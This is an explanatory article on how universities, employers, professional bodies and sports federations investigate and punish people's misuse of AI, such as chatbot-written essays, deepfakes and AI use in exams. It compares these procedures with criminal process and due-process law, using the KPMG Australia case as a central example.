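# Leagues, Employers and Universities as Enforcers Against AI Misuse

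## What it means for an institution to police AI misuse

Sports federations, employers and universities have long disciplined their own people for cheating, dishonesty and harassment. Since chatbots and image generators came into wide use, they have also had to deal with misconduct that involves AI. AI misuse means using an AI system in a way that breaks an institution's rules or harms someone, such as when a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote or an employee makes a fake sexual image of a colleague. The fake image may be a crime, but the essay almost never is, so nobody else will act on it if the university doesn't.

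A university that punishes a student for misusing AI in an essay acts as a de facto enforcer, meaning that it investigates and punishes misconduct though no law gave it that role. Its authority covers only its members, who accepted its rules by enrolling, registering or signing a contract. It can expel a student but can't punish an anonymous stranger who attacks that student online. Legal scholars speak of private ordering when a group makes and enforces rules for its own members without the state. Few institutions work entirely alone, though. A court can overturn a dismissal, a professional body can strike off the same person, and a platform can close the account. Layered governance is an arrangement in which institutions, professional bodies, platforms, regulators and courts each enforce part of the rules.

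### Where the power comes from

An employer's power comes from the employment contract, which requires staff to follow reasonable instructions and usually incorporates a handbook on confidentiality and the use of company systems. The most severe penalty an employer can impose under the contract is dismissal.

Universities rely on the terms that students accept when they enrol. The University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026) is based on the university's statutes, which forbid academic misconduct and give "unauthorised use of artificial intelligence" as an example of cheating. The statutes also oblige students to obey reasonable instructions from university officers. Oxford must itself follow the procedure unless there is a good reason not to in a particular case.

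In sport, the chain of agreements between institution and member is longer. A chess player joins a club or a national federation, the national federation belongs to the international one, and the international federation's statutes apply to the player through those memberships. In the large North American leagues, a union negotiates for the players, and the league's power to fine or suspend them rests largely on its collective agreement with that union. This affects how freely players have consented, because their union can refuse to sign the agreement, while a students' union may just be consulted about a misconduct code.

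Exam boards in England are a mixed case because they punish cheating under their own rules but answer to a state regulator, Ofqual. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), the chief regulator told the boards that they must take all reasonable steps to protect the integrity of their assessments.

### Four kinds of misuse

Using banned help is the most common charge in education. Examples include a chess player consulting an engine during a game and a student presenting a chatbot's work as their own. Oxford's definition includes the use of translation software and paraphrasing tools, and a student who rewrites the AI's output is still guilty. Using such help is wrong only because a rule forbids it. *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (2026), in the student newspaper *Palatinate*, reports that programmes at Durham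 University can label an assessment anywhere from "No GenAI Allowed" to "Embedded", which requires students to use the technology.

Fake depictions of people, by contrast, harm someone whether or not a rule forbids them. The usual form is the deepfake, an image, video or sound recording made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. One example is a nude picture that a pupil makes from a classmate's holiday photograph.

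Institutions also police fabricated records and references. A student might use an image generator to forge a doctor's letter and get more time for an essay. *Part A academic disciplinary procedures*, guidance from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, lists such falsified evidence as academic misconduct and adds that it may also count as non-academic misconduct. Invented references are harder to judge, because chatbots sometimes cite works that do not exist and a person can submit such a citation without knowing it is false.

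The last kind of misuse is giving confidential material to an AI tool. A nurse who pastes patient notes into a public chatbot to get a summary has done wrong even if the summary is perfect, because disclosing the notes is the harm. The employer may have good evidence of this in its network logs, whereas someone investigating a suspicious essay often has little but the text.

### A typical case, step by step

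Oxford's procedure and the OIA's guidance together describe fairly well what happens when a marker at an English university thinks a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Each stage of the process has a counterpart in a criminal case.

At Oxford, a marker who suspects misuse tells the chair of the examiners, who analyses the work and judges how serious the matter is. The examiners can settle a minor case themselves as poor academic practice. For anything worse, the chair sends a written report to the office of the Proctors, the senior officers who uphold the university's rules. A colleague of the student's teacher therefore makes the first judgement, whereas the police decide whether to investigate a serious crime. Oxford also usually acts only on conduct from the six months before the allegation, while English law sets no general time limit on prosecuting serious crimes. At other institutions,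 the first alert may come from an AI detector, software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Detectors sometimes give false positives, flagging people who did nothing wrong.

The next step is preserving the evidence, and a university has much weaker tools for this than the police. Detectives can get a warrant to search a home and seize a laptop, while university caseworkers have only the submitted file and the student's earlier work and must ask for anything else. OIA's *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct suggests that they ask the student directly for notes and drafts. If they rely on metadata, the hidden record of when and how someone edited a file, they should explain what they think it proves and let the student respond. An employer is better placed because it usually owns the computer and the accounts.

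The student learns at the interview what they are suspected of and why. The OIA expects universities to put this in writing and to share all relevant evidence, including any detector's report. Staff may then hold a viva, an oral examination on the content of the essay, and should allow for the time since the student wrote it. A suspect in an English police station gets free legal advice and may stay silent, though a court can sometimes draw conclusions from the silence. A student who says nothing at a viva will very likely lose the case. The OIA's *Good disciplinary procedures* recommends allowing lawyers only in complex cases or where the consequences could be very serious.

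Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

At Oxford a caseworker investigates and a single Proctor decides whether to bring formal proceedings. In the criminal system the police investigate, but in most serious cases a separate body, the Crown Prosecution Service, decides whether to charge. An Oxford student can admit the breach and accept the Proctor's proposed penalty without a hearing, unless the penalty is among the most serious. This resembles a guilty plea, except that after a guilty plea a judge sets the sentence, not the prosecutor.

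If the student contests the charge, a Proctor can decide the case, but only with the student's consent. Serious cases, and those where the student doesn't consent, go to the Student Disciplinary Panel. At Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada, a council of trained faculty members decides such cases. Disciplinary hearings are private, whereas criminal defendants face magistrates or a jury, usually in open court. The OIA advises universities to tell as few people as possible, and an Oxford student who breaks confidentiality commits a further offence. Confidentiality protects innocent students' reputations, but it also means outsiders can seldom check whether panels treat similar cases alike.

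The finding depends on the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which in practice means the jury has to be sure, according to University of Cambridge guidance. Most disciplinary bodies need only decide that the person more likely than not did it, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. In both settings the accuser carries the burden of proof, and the OIA insists that a panel needs evidence, not just a belief that something probably happened.

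The gap between the two standards matters a lot in AI cases. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, and the charity Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff between June and September 2026. The regulator's *Making AI work for students* (2026) concluded that it is usually not possible to establish conclusively whether a student kept to the AI rules. Under the criminal standard, a large share of contested essay cases would presumably fail. Intent also counts for less than in a criminal court, where most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. Oxford does not treat a lack of intent to deceive as a mitigating factor, though deliberate deceit can increase the penalty.

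Penalties range from a warning, to a capped or zero mark, to expulsion. A university can also revoke a degree years after awarding it. Exam boards can cancel a whole qualification. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* reports 1,125 cases in 2025 in which students lost an entire GCSE or A level, the main school-leaving qualifications in England. That figure covers cheating of every kind. No institution can imprison anyone or give them a criminal record. The harshest penalty is exclusion, by dismissal, expulsion or a lifetime ban from a sport, which may end the career of a trainee nurse or a professional athlete.

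An Oxford student can appeal to a further panel on specified grounds, and the university aims to finish the whole process, including any appeal, within 90 days of the report. The OIA recommends a similar limit. Not every university is that fast. Randfield's *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use* describes a Toronto Metropolitan student whose professor thought that the language of her essay was too complex and that AI had invented one of its sources. She denies using AI. The essay was for a summer 2025 course, and the university had still not resolved the case by 16 March.

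The last stage is outside review, as when a convicted defendant appeals to a higher court. A student in England or Wales who has used up the internal appeals can complain to the OIA, a dismissed employee can go to an employment tribunal, and many athletes can challenge a ban at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Few AI cases get that far. The OIA reports that it still receives few complaints about AI, even as cases inside universities rise. It suspects that students who receive a mild penalty or a chance to learn from the mistake see less reason to complain.

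### Public and private institutions

In the United States, the Constitution binds public institutions, such as state universities, public school districts and cities that employ police officers, but not private colleges, companies or sports leagues. In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs college sport, was not a state actor even though its pressure had led a public university to move against its basketball coach.

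If a student at a state university posts a satirical deepfake of the dean, the university must consider whether the First Amendment protects it. The university also owes the student due process, which includes protections such as notice, access to the evidence, a chance to respond and an impartial decision. A private college can mostly follow its own handbook in the same situation, unless state law restricts it, as California's does for student speech.

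The distinction between public and private institutions also affects interviews. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors cannot use a statement that a public employer obtained from an officer by threatening dismissal. That constitutional rule does not apply when a private company makes the same threat on its own initiative.

Private institutions must still keep the promises in their contracts, and courts can hold them to their published procedures. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, covers any school, public or private, that takes federal money, which matters in cases of fake sexual images of pupils. In Britain, the divide between public and private institutions is less sharp for students. Courts generally treat universities as public bodies when reviewing disciplinary decisions, and the OIA also hears complaints from students at private providers.

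### How many cases there are

The best-known national figure comes from *The Guardian*, which sent freedom of information requests to 155 British universities and got answers from 131. According to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*, the newspaper counted almost 7,000 confirmed cases of cheating with AI in 2023-24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Early data suggested a rate of about 7.5 per 1,000 in 2024-25.

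The count is incomplete because, according to Oneindia's *CheatGPT?*, more than a quarter of the universities that replied did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category. Some of the rise in recorded cases may therefore reflect better labelling. Plagiarism cases fell over the same period, which suggests that some students switched methods rather than starting to cheat for the first time.

England has official figures for school exams, and they are much lower than those for universities. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) records 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier, out of 5,025 student malpractice cases of all kinds. Nearly 1.4 million students received results, so there was roughly one AI case for every 14,000 students. Pupils sit most of these papers under supervision, which probably explains much of the difference from universities.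 In vocational and technical qualifications, FE Week (2026) reported that 320 of the 420 plagiarism cases in 2024-25 involved AI.

The number of AI cases an institution reports depends heavily on what it counts. Durham has about 21,000 students, so at *The Guardian*'s average rate it would record more than a hundred cases a year. Its central discipline committee has received no AI case since 2023-24, but that figure leaves out cases the departments settled themselves. Cambridge recorded its first three AI cases in the year to November 2024. According to Varsity's *University creates 'AI' category for academic misconduct after rise in cases*, revised rules now require Cambridge departments to report every misconduct case centrally, including those they resolve themselves. Toronto Metropolitan's ombudsperson found that some instructors had penalised students without reporting their suspicions,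 so those penalties appear in no statistics.

Universities also suspect more students of AI misuse than they find guilty. The University of Hull (2024) investigated 85 suspected AI cases from 2022-23 and by April 2024 had found 56 students guilty, with 12 cases still open. London South Bank University's *FOI 25036 Response* lists 21 AI cases from 2024-25, of which 7 were dismissed and 14 led to a penalty, with no expulsions. The OIA concedes that its complaints data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected. Ofqual wrote in November 2026 that it is increasingly difficult to establish reliably whether unsupervised work is entirely the student's own, and it plans to propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and English.

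## The argument for letting institutions act first

Supporters of this view think a university, employer or league should deal with AI misuse by its own members before any public authority does, and that the state should step in only where the institution fails or cannot act. They argue that the institution already holds much of the evidence and knows what its rules mean. The lecturer who set an assignment can explain in a sentence which uses of AI it allowed, while a court would need witnesses to establish this.

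Institutions are also usually faster. Oxford has a 90-day target, while a contested case in an English Crown Court can take years to come to trial, by which time the student has graduated. Institutions can also give small penalties for small wrongs. A lecturer can make someone redo an essay, but a criminal conviction does lasting damage even when the sentence is light. Regulators have a related idea called the enforcement pyramid, in which they try mild responses first and harsher ones if those fail.

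Finally, much AI misuse breaks no law. In England, the Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 made it a crime to sell essays to students but not to hand one in, so Parliament left universities to deal with students who do. Making a sexual deepfake without sharing it was not a crime in Hong Kong in 2025, but the University of Hong Kong could still discipline a student over such images of women he knew.

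### Ranchers and diamond dealers

The scholarship behind this view includes *Order without Law* (1991), in which the American legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, in rural northern California. He wanted to test a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase, who used the example of cattle straying onto a farmer's crops. Coase reasoned that if bargaining cost nothing, the rancher and farmer would reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. Shasta County suited the test because it had two legal regimes. In "open range" a rancher usually owed nothing for damage his cattle did on unfenced land, and in "closed range" he was liable even if he had been careful.

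Ellickson found that the neighbours hardly bargained over these rules. Many had the law wrong, but this made little difference to how they behaved. They shared a norm that an owner answers for what his animals do. Someone who found a stray cow would phone the owner, put up with minor damage and count it against favours they owed him. If an owner kept offending, the neighbours gossiped about him, then threatened to harm his animals, and only then complained to officials or asked for money. Most thought it wrong to sue a neighbour.

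His explanation was that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that serve their members' overall welfare in everyday dealings. In a close-knit group, as he defined it, members have some power over one another and news of who did what travels easily. His own evidence showed that informal norms worked less well outside those conditions. When a motorist hit a cow on the road, the two sides were usually strangers, and insurers and the law played a much larger part. One large rancher ignored the gossip about his roaming cattle, and some of his neighbours petitioned the county to change the legal status of the land.

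Lisa Bernstein's "Opting Out of the Legal System" (1992) describes a more formal arrangement. People joining the New York Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take trade disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead. The club received about 150 disputes a year, and roughly 85% settled at a compulsory conciliation stage. Fellow dealers decided the rest, relying heavily on trade custom, and did not have to give written reasons. The club kept the outcome secret as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, it posted his name in the trading hall and told the other diamond exchanges around the world, which could end his career in a business that ran on trust and credit.

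Bernstein's diamond dealers could not easily escape a sanction, because the exchanges shared information. A large university is much less like that. Students spend a few years there, most of them never meet, and someone who leaves under suspicion of misconduct may be able to enrol elsewhere. The professions resemble the diamond trade more closely, since an accountant who changes firms usually stays in the same professional body.

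Two British cases illustrate how professional bodies treat AI misuse. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) disciplined a student member who had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to answer 27 questions in an employer's internal audit training test in January 2025. According to ICAS's *Disciplinary* notice, its committee accepted that the student had been under heavy personal pressure and had not meant to deceive the firm, but still called the conduct cheating and a breach of the duty of integrity. Because the student admitted it early and had a clean record, the committee issued only a reprimand, without a fine, costs or publication of the student's name. Tax Adviser's *Disciplinary reports* (2026) record that a student member of the Association of Taxation Technicians used generative AI in a professional examination and received a two-year censure and a bill for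 £5,386 in costs. The student appealed, and a tribunal dismissed the appeal in March 2026.

A prosecutor seems very unlikely to take either case. The Scottish committee also showed the kind of judgment this argument depends on. It weighed one mistake by one trainee against the profession's reputation and chose a penalty that would probably not end the trainee's career.

### How punishment deters

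The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment. Someone thinking of breaking a rule compares what they would gain with the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. If the police punish 1% of those who commit some form of AI misuse, with a severe penalty worth 100 units, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If an institution punishes 30% of them with a penalty of only 10 units, the expected penalty is 0.30 × 10 = 3 units. A person who stands to gain 2 units would therefore be deterred by the institution but not by the police.

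These numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. To match the institution, the state would have to triple its penalty to 300 units or catch three times as many people. The institution loses its advantage if its own rate of punishment falls to 10%, because 0.10 × 10 is also 1 unit. The rate may well be lower than that for take-home essays, because universities can rarely establish who wrote the text. A rate of 30% seems more plausible for a test on a company's own computers.

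Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, which suggests that simply multiplying the two understates the case for frequent small penalties. Mistaken penalties weaken that case. If the institution also punishes 5% of honest members, they face an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, and the extra expected penalty for cheating falls from 3 units to 2.5.

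The calculation fails for two kinds of offender. A member who can leave never faces a penalty worse than the loss from leaving. If an employee would lose 2 units by resigning and finding a similar job, the expected penalty is at most 0.30 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the expected penalty from the police. An anonymous offender faces no expected penalty, because the probability of punishment is zero.

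### KPMG Australia

The accounting firm KPMG Australia is close to the ideal case for institutions acting first. It owned the systems on which the misuse happened, it set the rule, and its staff had a lot to lose. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that the firm has about 10,000 staff and runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year. The tests are open-book, so staff may download and consult the course materials, but they may not upload them to an AI tool during the test.

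In July 2025 a KPMG partner in Australia took a mandatory course on using AI. To answer an exam question, the partner put a reference manual that the course recommended downloading into an AI tool. The firm's monitoring detected this in August. After an internal investigation, the firm fined the partner more than A$10,000, to be taken from future income, and made them retake the test, The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* reported. The firm has not named the partner, who is a registered company auditor.

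Only an insider could sensibly police a rule like this one. KPMG wants its people to use AI. KPMG Australia (2025) reported that 10,500 people were using its in-house assistant, KymChat, and that it had awarded 7,300 AI training badges in the year to June 2025. Uploading a manual to an AI tool and asking it a question would be ordinary work on most days, but it was misconduct here because of when the partner did it.

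The partner was one of 28 people the firm caught using AI in internal tests between July 2025 and February 2026. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reports that the other 27 were managers or more junior staff. If the tests are spread evenly over the year, that is fewer than one case for every 400 tests. The figure counts only people caught, so it could mean that few staff cheat or that the monitoring misses most of those who do. The firm's history gives some reason for caution, as KPMG Australia was fined in 2021 after more than 1,100 staff shared exam answers, according to Scottish Financial News' *KPMG Australia penalises partner for using AI to cheat*.

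Andrew Yates, then the chief executive, said the firm began monitoring tests for AI use in 2024 and immediately found people breaking its AI policy. It responded with an education campaign and software that blocks access to AI during tests. An employer can make changes like these far faster than a court can. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, went further and ended remote exams because its safeguards could not keep up with the cheating.

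The A$10,000 fine is unlikely to hurt a partner badly. Everyone on KPMG Australia's national executive earned at least A$1.2 million in 2024-25, though an ordinary partner may earn much less. The greater threat was to the partner's professional standing, which was for another body to decide.

### The partner's report and the firm's promise

The partner reported the matter to the professional body, Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), which opened its own investigation. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), confirmed the incident with KPMG but said it would do nothing more until CA ANZ started disciplinary proceedings. ASIC explained that audit firms had no duty to report such misconduct, because the individual partner was responsible for telling CA ANZ. A firm has to notify ASIC only after CA ANZ has made a disciplinary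 finding, so the official response to a cheating auditor depended first on the auditor reporting it.

Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator who raised the case at a Senate hearing in February 2026, called this "a toothless system" and said it was extremely disappointing that no further action had been possible. It is also unclear how freely the firm came forward. KPMG says it told ASIC voluntarily. ASIC told Pocock that it contacted the firm because of a newspaper article in December 2025, and that before the article it had received no report from the firm about auditors cheating with AI. These accounts could both be true if the firm volunteered the details after ASIC contacted it.

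In response, KPMG promised to check that staff met their duty to report themselves, and to publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results. Accounting Times thought that publishing the number would put pressure on rival firms to do the same.

The results announcement by KPMG Australia (2026), published on 24 August 2026, covers revenue of A$2.257 billion, a plan to cut about 5% of the workforce and the damage from the firm's conduct and whistleblower problems, but it gives no figure for AI cheating. If the firm has kept its promise, it did so elsewhere, perhaps in the data it publishes each year on staff conduct. In the 2024-25 edition, a panel reviewed 37 serious matters, upheld 32 of them and issued 16 warnings, while 16 people left. The data has no category for AI, although by Yates's account the firm was already catching people by then.

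CA ANZ was still investigating the partner in February 2026, and no decision appears to be public. The case could end quietly, because the conduct committee can settle a complaint by consent, as CA ANZ (2023) told a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales. The committee refers a case to the disciplinary tribunal if, for example, the member refuses to agree or the committee thinks the case deserves suspension, termination or a larger fine than it can impose. But the tribunal does punish members. It banned two former KPMG partners from practising in August 2026 in a separate scandal over confidential client information, as Accountants Daily's *Former KPMG partners given period practising ban* reported.

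That scandal weakens the case for trusting the firm to investigate itself. Yates, the executive ultimately responsible for whistleblowing and management-run investigations, resigned in May 2026, and KPMG Australia (2026) admitted that an internal investigation had lacked rigour. The scandal did not involve AI, but the same management had handled the AI cases and promised to publish them, and a firm that investigates its own people badly in one matter may do so in another.

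A defender of institutional action can fairly point out that KPMG caught the partner within about a month and punished conduct that no public authority had been looking for. ASIC could hardly have watched 20,000 training tests a year. The weakness showed after the punishment, when outsiders wanted to know what had happened. Ellickson argued that norms serve the members of a group, and warned that they can harm everyone else in doing so. Bernstein's diamond club could keep its rulings secret with little harm because the person wronged was usually another dealer, who knew the outcome. When an auditor cheats on a training test, the people with most at stake are the investors who rely on the audits, and they do not belong to the group. The Scottish accountants withheld the student's name in their notice but still told the public what the student had done, what the penalty was and why.

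## The argument for requiring court-like safeguards

KPMG wrote the rule that its partner broke, ran the monitoring that caught the partner, investigated the case and set the fine. Critics of such arrangements may accept that the firm was the right body to act but still object that nobody independent reviewed its decision. They would let institutions punish AI misuse only if the accused member gets court-like protections, above all access to the evidence, time to answer it and a decision-maker with no stake in the result.

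Supporters of court-like safeguards argue that the protections should depend on how much the accused member can lose, whatever the law calls the proceeding. An expelled student may lose years of fees and the profession they were training for. A UK university that expels an overseas student must also tell the Home Office, which normally cancels the visa. A first-time shoplifter usually loses far less from a conviction, yet gets an independent court and the criminal standard of proof.

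Court-like safeguards matter more because discipline uses a low standard of proof. On the balance of probabilities, a panel that is 60% sure a chatbot wrote an essay should find the student guilty. If its confidence is accurate, it will be wrong in 40 of every 100 such cases. Safeguards can reduce those errors without changing the standard. A student who sees the evidence may produce drafts that lower the panel's confidence to 10%, and a student who can't explain the essay may raise it to 90%.

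Members also have little say in the rules. Fellow traders judged the diamond dealers Lisa Bernstein studied, and a dealer who lost a case one year might help decide someone else's the next. A student, by contrast, must accept the misconduct code to enrol, and other universities have much the same code. The panel members are usually colleagues of the accuser, and a university that has bought a detector has some incentive to trust it.

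### Public institutions in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this to nine pupils whom public schools in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended for up to ten days without a hearing. Dwight Lopez's school had suspended him and at least 75 others on the same day over a lunchroom disturbance. He said he was a bystander, and nobody from the school testified otherwise.

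Five of the nine justices sided with the pupils, reasoning that Ohio had given children a right to schooling, which counted as property, and that a misconduct record could damage their reputations, which engaged their liberty. Before a suspension of ten days or less, a school must therefore tell the pupil the charge and, if the pupil denies it, explain its evidence and listen to the pupil's side. This can be a conversation minutes after the incident, and a school can remove a dangerous pupil first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The majority did not require lawyers, witnesses or cross-examination for short suspensions, but said that longer suspensions and expulsions might need more formal procedures.

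To decide how much more, courts use three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped the payments. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed these considerations:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce that risk;
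3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve, and that he could get a full hearing and back payments later. It also held that judges should assess the risk of error in typical cases, not rare exceptions.

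### The three factors and a detector score

Suppose a state university accuses a student because a detector rated her essay 92% likely to be written by AI. The lecturer has no other evidence, and the university proposes to suspend her for a year. Her private interest is plainly larger than that of Lopez, who was suspended for ten days. The Supreme Court has assumed, but never squarely decided, that university students have a protected interest in their studies. Lower courts, however, have required fair procedures for expulsion from public colleges since *Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education* (1961).

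The detector's report is not comparable to the medical reports in *Mathews*, though the university might argue otherwise because both are technical documents that address a factual question. Eldridge's doctors had examined him, and he could answer them with other doctors. The detector's score is an estimate from patterns in the text. Steptoe, an American law firm that advises universities, warns that such a score cannot establish whether a student used AI. Whether this student did so depends partly on whether she is telling the truth, and the Court accepted in *Mathews* that written evidence is a poor basis for a decision when credibility is in dispute.

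Invented numbers show how the second and third factors conflict. Suppose the university accuses 100 students a year on scores alone, and 20 of them are innocent. If it convicts them all, it makes 20 mistakes. If it instead spends two hours on each student, showing them the score, looking at their drafts and asking them about the essay, it clears 15 of the innocent students and, by mistake, 5 of the guilty ones. This takes 200 hours, or about 13 hours for each innocent student cleared. The university then gives the remaining 80 a full hearing with lawyers and cross-examination, at 20 hours each. If that clears two more innocent students, it takes 1,600 hours, or 800 for each.

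A court would very probably require the two-hour meeting. It might well not require the full hearing for a one-year suspension, though the case for one is stronger if the penalty is expulsion. The answer also depends on error rates, which universities seldom know and which are hard to estimate from appeals. In *Mathews*, one side put the rate of reversals by officials at 58.6%, counting only cases that had reached a late stage of appeal, and the other put it at 3.3%, counting nearly all cases.

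A university can avoid much of this by treating suspected cheating as an academic matter. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978) that a public university need not hold a hearing before it dismisses a student for poor academic work. Cheating is normally a disciplinary charge because it concerns the student's conduct, not the quality of the work. But if a lecturer suspects that a student used a chatbot and simply gives the essay a low mark for weak argument, the student has no charge to answer.

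### Private bodies

The promises that bind a private college in the United States are mostly in its handbook, which courts generally treat as part of a contract, or at least as rules the college must respect. New York's highest court held in *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980) that a private college must substantially follow its published procedure for suspension or expulsion. New York judges can also overturn a private university's decision if it was arbitrary, meaning it had no sound basis in reason or ignored the facts. In January 2026, a judge relied on this kind of review in refusing to dismiss a student's challenge to Adelphi University over an accusation of AI use.

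English courts take a similar approach to private sports bodies. In *Bradley v Jockey Club* (2004), a case about a former jockey's ban from racing, the High Court judge described his role as supervisory. He checked whether the body had stayed within lawful limits and did not decide the penalty afresh.

Contract law gives weak support to people who want court-like safeguards. A college must provide a hearing, an adviser and an appeal if it promises them, but if it promises only a short meeting with the dean, it owes little more than that. The college can also rewrite its handbook for next year's students. Review for arbitrariness provides a minimum level of protection, but a panel can weigh the evidence badly without being arbitrary.

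### Employers

In Britain, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must satisfy an employment tribunal that conduct was the real reason, and the tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably. Under the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer must have genuinely believed that the employee committed the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Tribunals also take account of a code by Acas, the state conciliation service, under which the employee should get written notice of the allegation, a meeting and an appeal. A tribunal can add up to 25% to the compensation if the employer unreasonably ignored the code. Employees generally need two years' service to claim, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027.

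The *Burchell* test does more to ensure a reasonable process than to protect innocent employees. A manager might reasonably conclude from a login record that an employee made a deepfake of a colleague. Even if someone else turns out to have used the account, the dismissal can be fair, because the tribunal judges what the employer reasonably believed at the time.

Unionised workers in the United States often have more protection, because their agreements usually allow dismissal only for just cause. An arbitrator whom the union and the employer choose together decides whether there was just cause. Many arbitrators draw on seven questions that Carroll Daugherty set out in a 1966 award called *Enterprise Wire*. They include whether the worker was warned of the rule and the consequences of breaking it, whether the employer investigated fairly before acting, whether it treated others the same way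 and whether the penalty fitted the offence. If a company sacked a clerk for pasting client data into a chatbot while her manager was openly doing the same, an arbitrator would probably give her the job back, perhaps with a suspension instead.

Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Most of the rest work "at will", so a private employer can dismiss them over a barely checked accusation of AI misuse, as long as its real reason isn't unlawful, such as the worker's race. Many public employees have more protection. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Mathews* that it had approved a procedure that gave federal employees the charge in writing, time to reply and a chance to speak before dismissal, with a full hearing afterwards.

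### Sport

Sports bodies can demand more from the accused than universities usually do. Janie Soublière, an arbitrator at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and Björn Hessert, a lawyer there, describe these powers in the court's *CAS Bulletin* (2024). A federation can open an investigation on little more than word of a possible offence. At international cricket matches, an anti-corruption manager may search anyone in the players' area without giving a reason, as long as a third party is present. Tennis players agree to cooperate with the sport's integrity investigators, who can demand their phones and laptops and copy the contents. Refusing is itself an offence, so players have no practical right to silence, even if the police later obtain what they handed over.

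Soublière and Hessert argue that the more intrusive an investigation is, the more clearly the rules should authorise it. They are also wary of charges such as bringing the sport into disrepute, because members need to know in advance what conduct is forbidden and what the penalty could be. A federation with no rule on deepfakes might well use such a charge.

The main safeguard is an appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne that registered more than 900 cases in 2023. Its panels can review the facts and the law from scratch, so a fair hearing there can make up for an unfair one in the federation. Panels do overturn decisions. In October 2026, for example, one ordered the International Ice Hockey Federation to readmit Russian teams because there was too little evidence for the federation's security concerns (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2026).

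Further appeal has been much weaker. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court can set aside a CAS award on a few grounds, such as incompatibility with public policy, but it dismissed every challenge it heard in 2024, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Bulletin* (2025). It can also annul an award through revision when new evidence comes to light. It did so in January 2026 with the award that had cost the American gymnast Jordan Chiles her Olympic bronze medal, according to Mondaq's *Swiss Supreme Court upholds request for revision of CAS arbitration award*. Homburger, the firm that represented her, counts this as only the sixth such revision since 1989.

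Two European rulings in 2025 called for closer review. Caster Semenya, a South African runner, had challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in women's events, and lost at CAS and then at the Swiss court. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated her right to a fair hearing. According to the court's press release, *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025), the Swiss court owed her case a "particularly rigorous examination" because governing bodies can set the terms for athletes, this one had imposed CAS on her as the only forum, and the dispute concerned her fundamental rights. It found that the Swiss court had instead interpreted public policy very narrowly and left unaddressed doubts that the CAS panel had expressed. The Grand Chamber did not rule on whether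 the testosterone rules were discriminatory, because it found that this complaint fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction.

Three weeks later the EU's top court decided a case about penalties that FIFA, football's world governing body, had imposed on the Belgian club RFC Seraing. FIFA had fined the club and barred it from registering players for several periods because it had sold an investor a share in its players' economic rights. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the penalties, and Belgian courts then treated the matter as closed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025) rejects that approach. Because FIFA had imposed arbitration on the club, courts in EU countries must be able to examine in depth whether a CAS award respects EU public policy, meaning the most fundamental rules of EU law. They must also be able to suspend a penalty during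 that review and disregard any sports rule that would prevent this.

A professional chess player banned in the EU for using an engine could probably rely on the *Seraing* ruling, since the ban would affect their living. The ruling would not entitle them to a full retrial, because the judges limited review to public policy, although the court's adviser had proposed review against all EU law. The Strasbourg ruling in Semenya's case may apply less widely. In December 2025 the Swiss court refused to apply it to a footballer who owed compensation for leaving a Russian club. According to Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026), the Swiss judges said that forced arbitration does not cover ordinary contract disputes between clubs and players. A disciplinary ban looks closer to Semenya's case than to the footballer's, but the Swiss court could still disagree.

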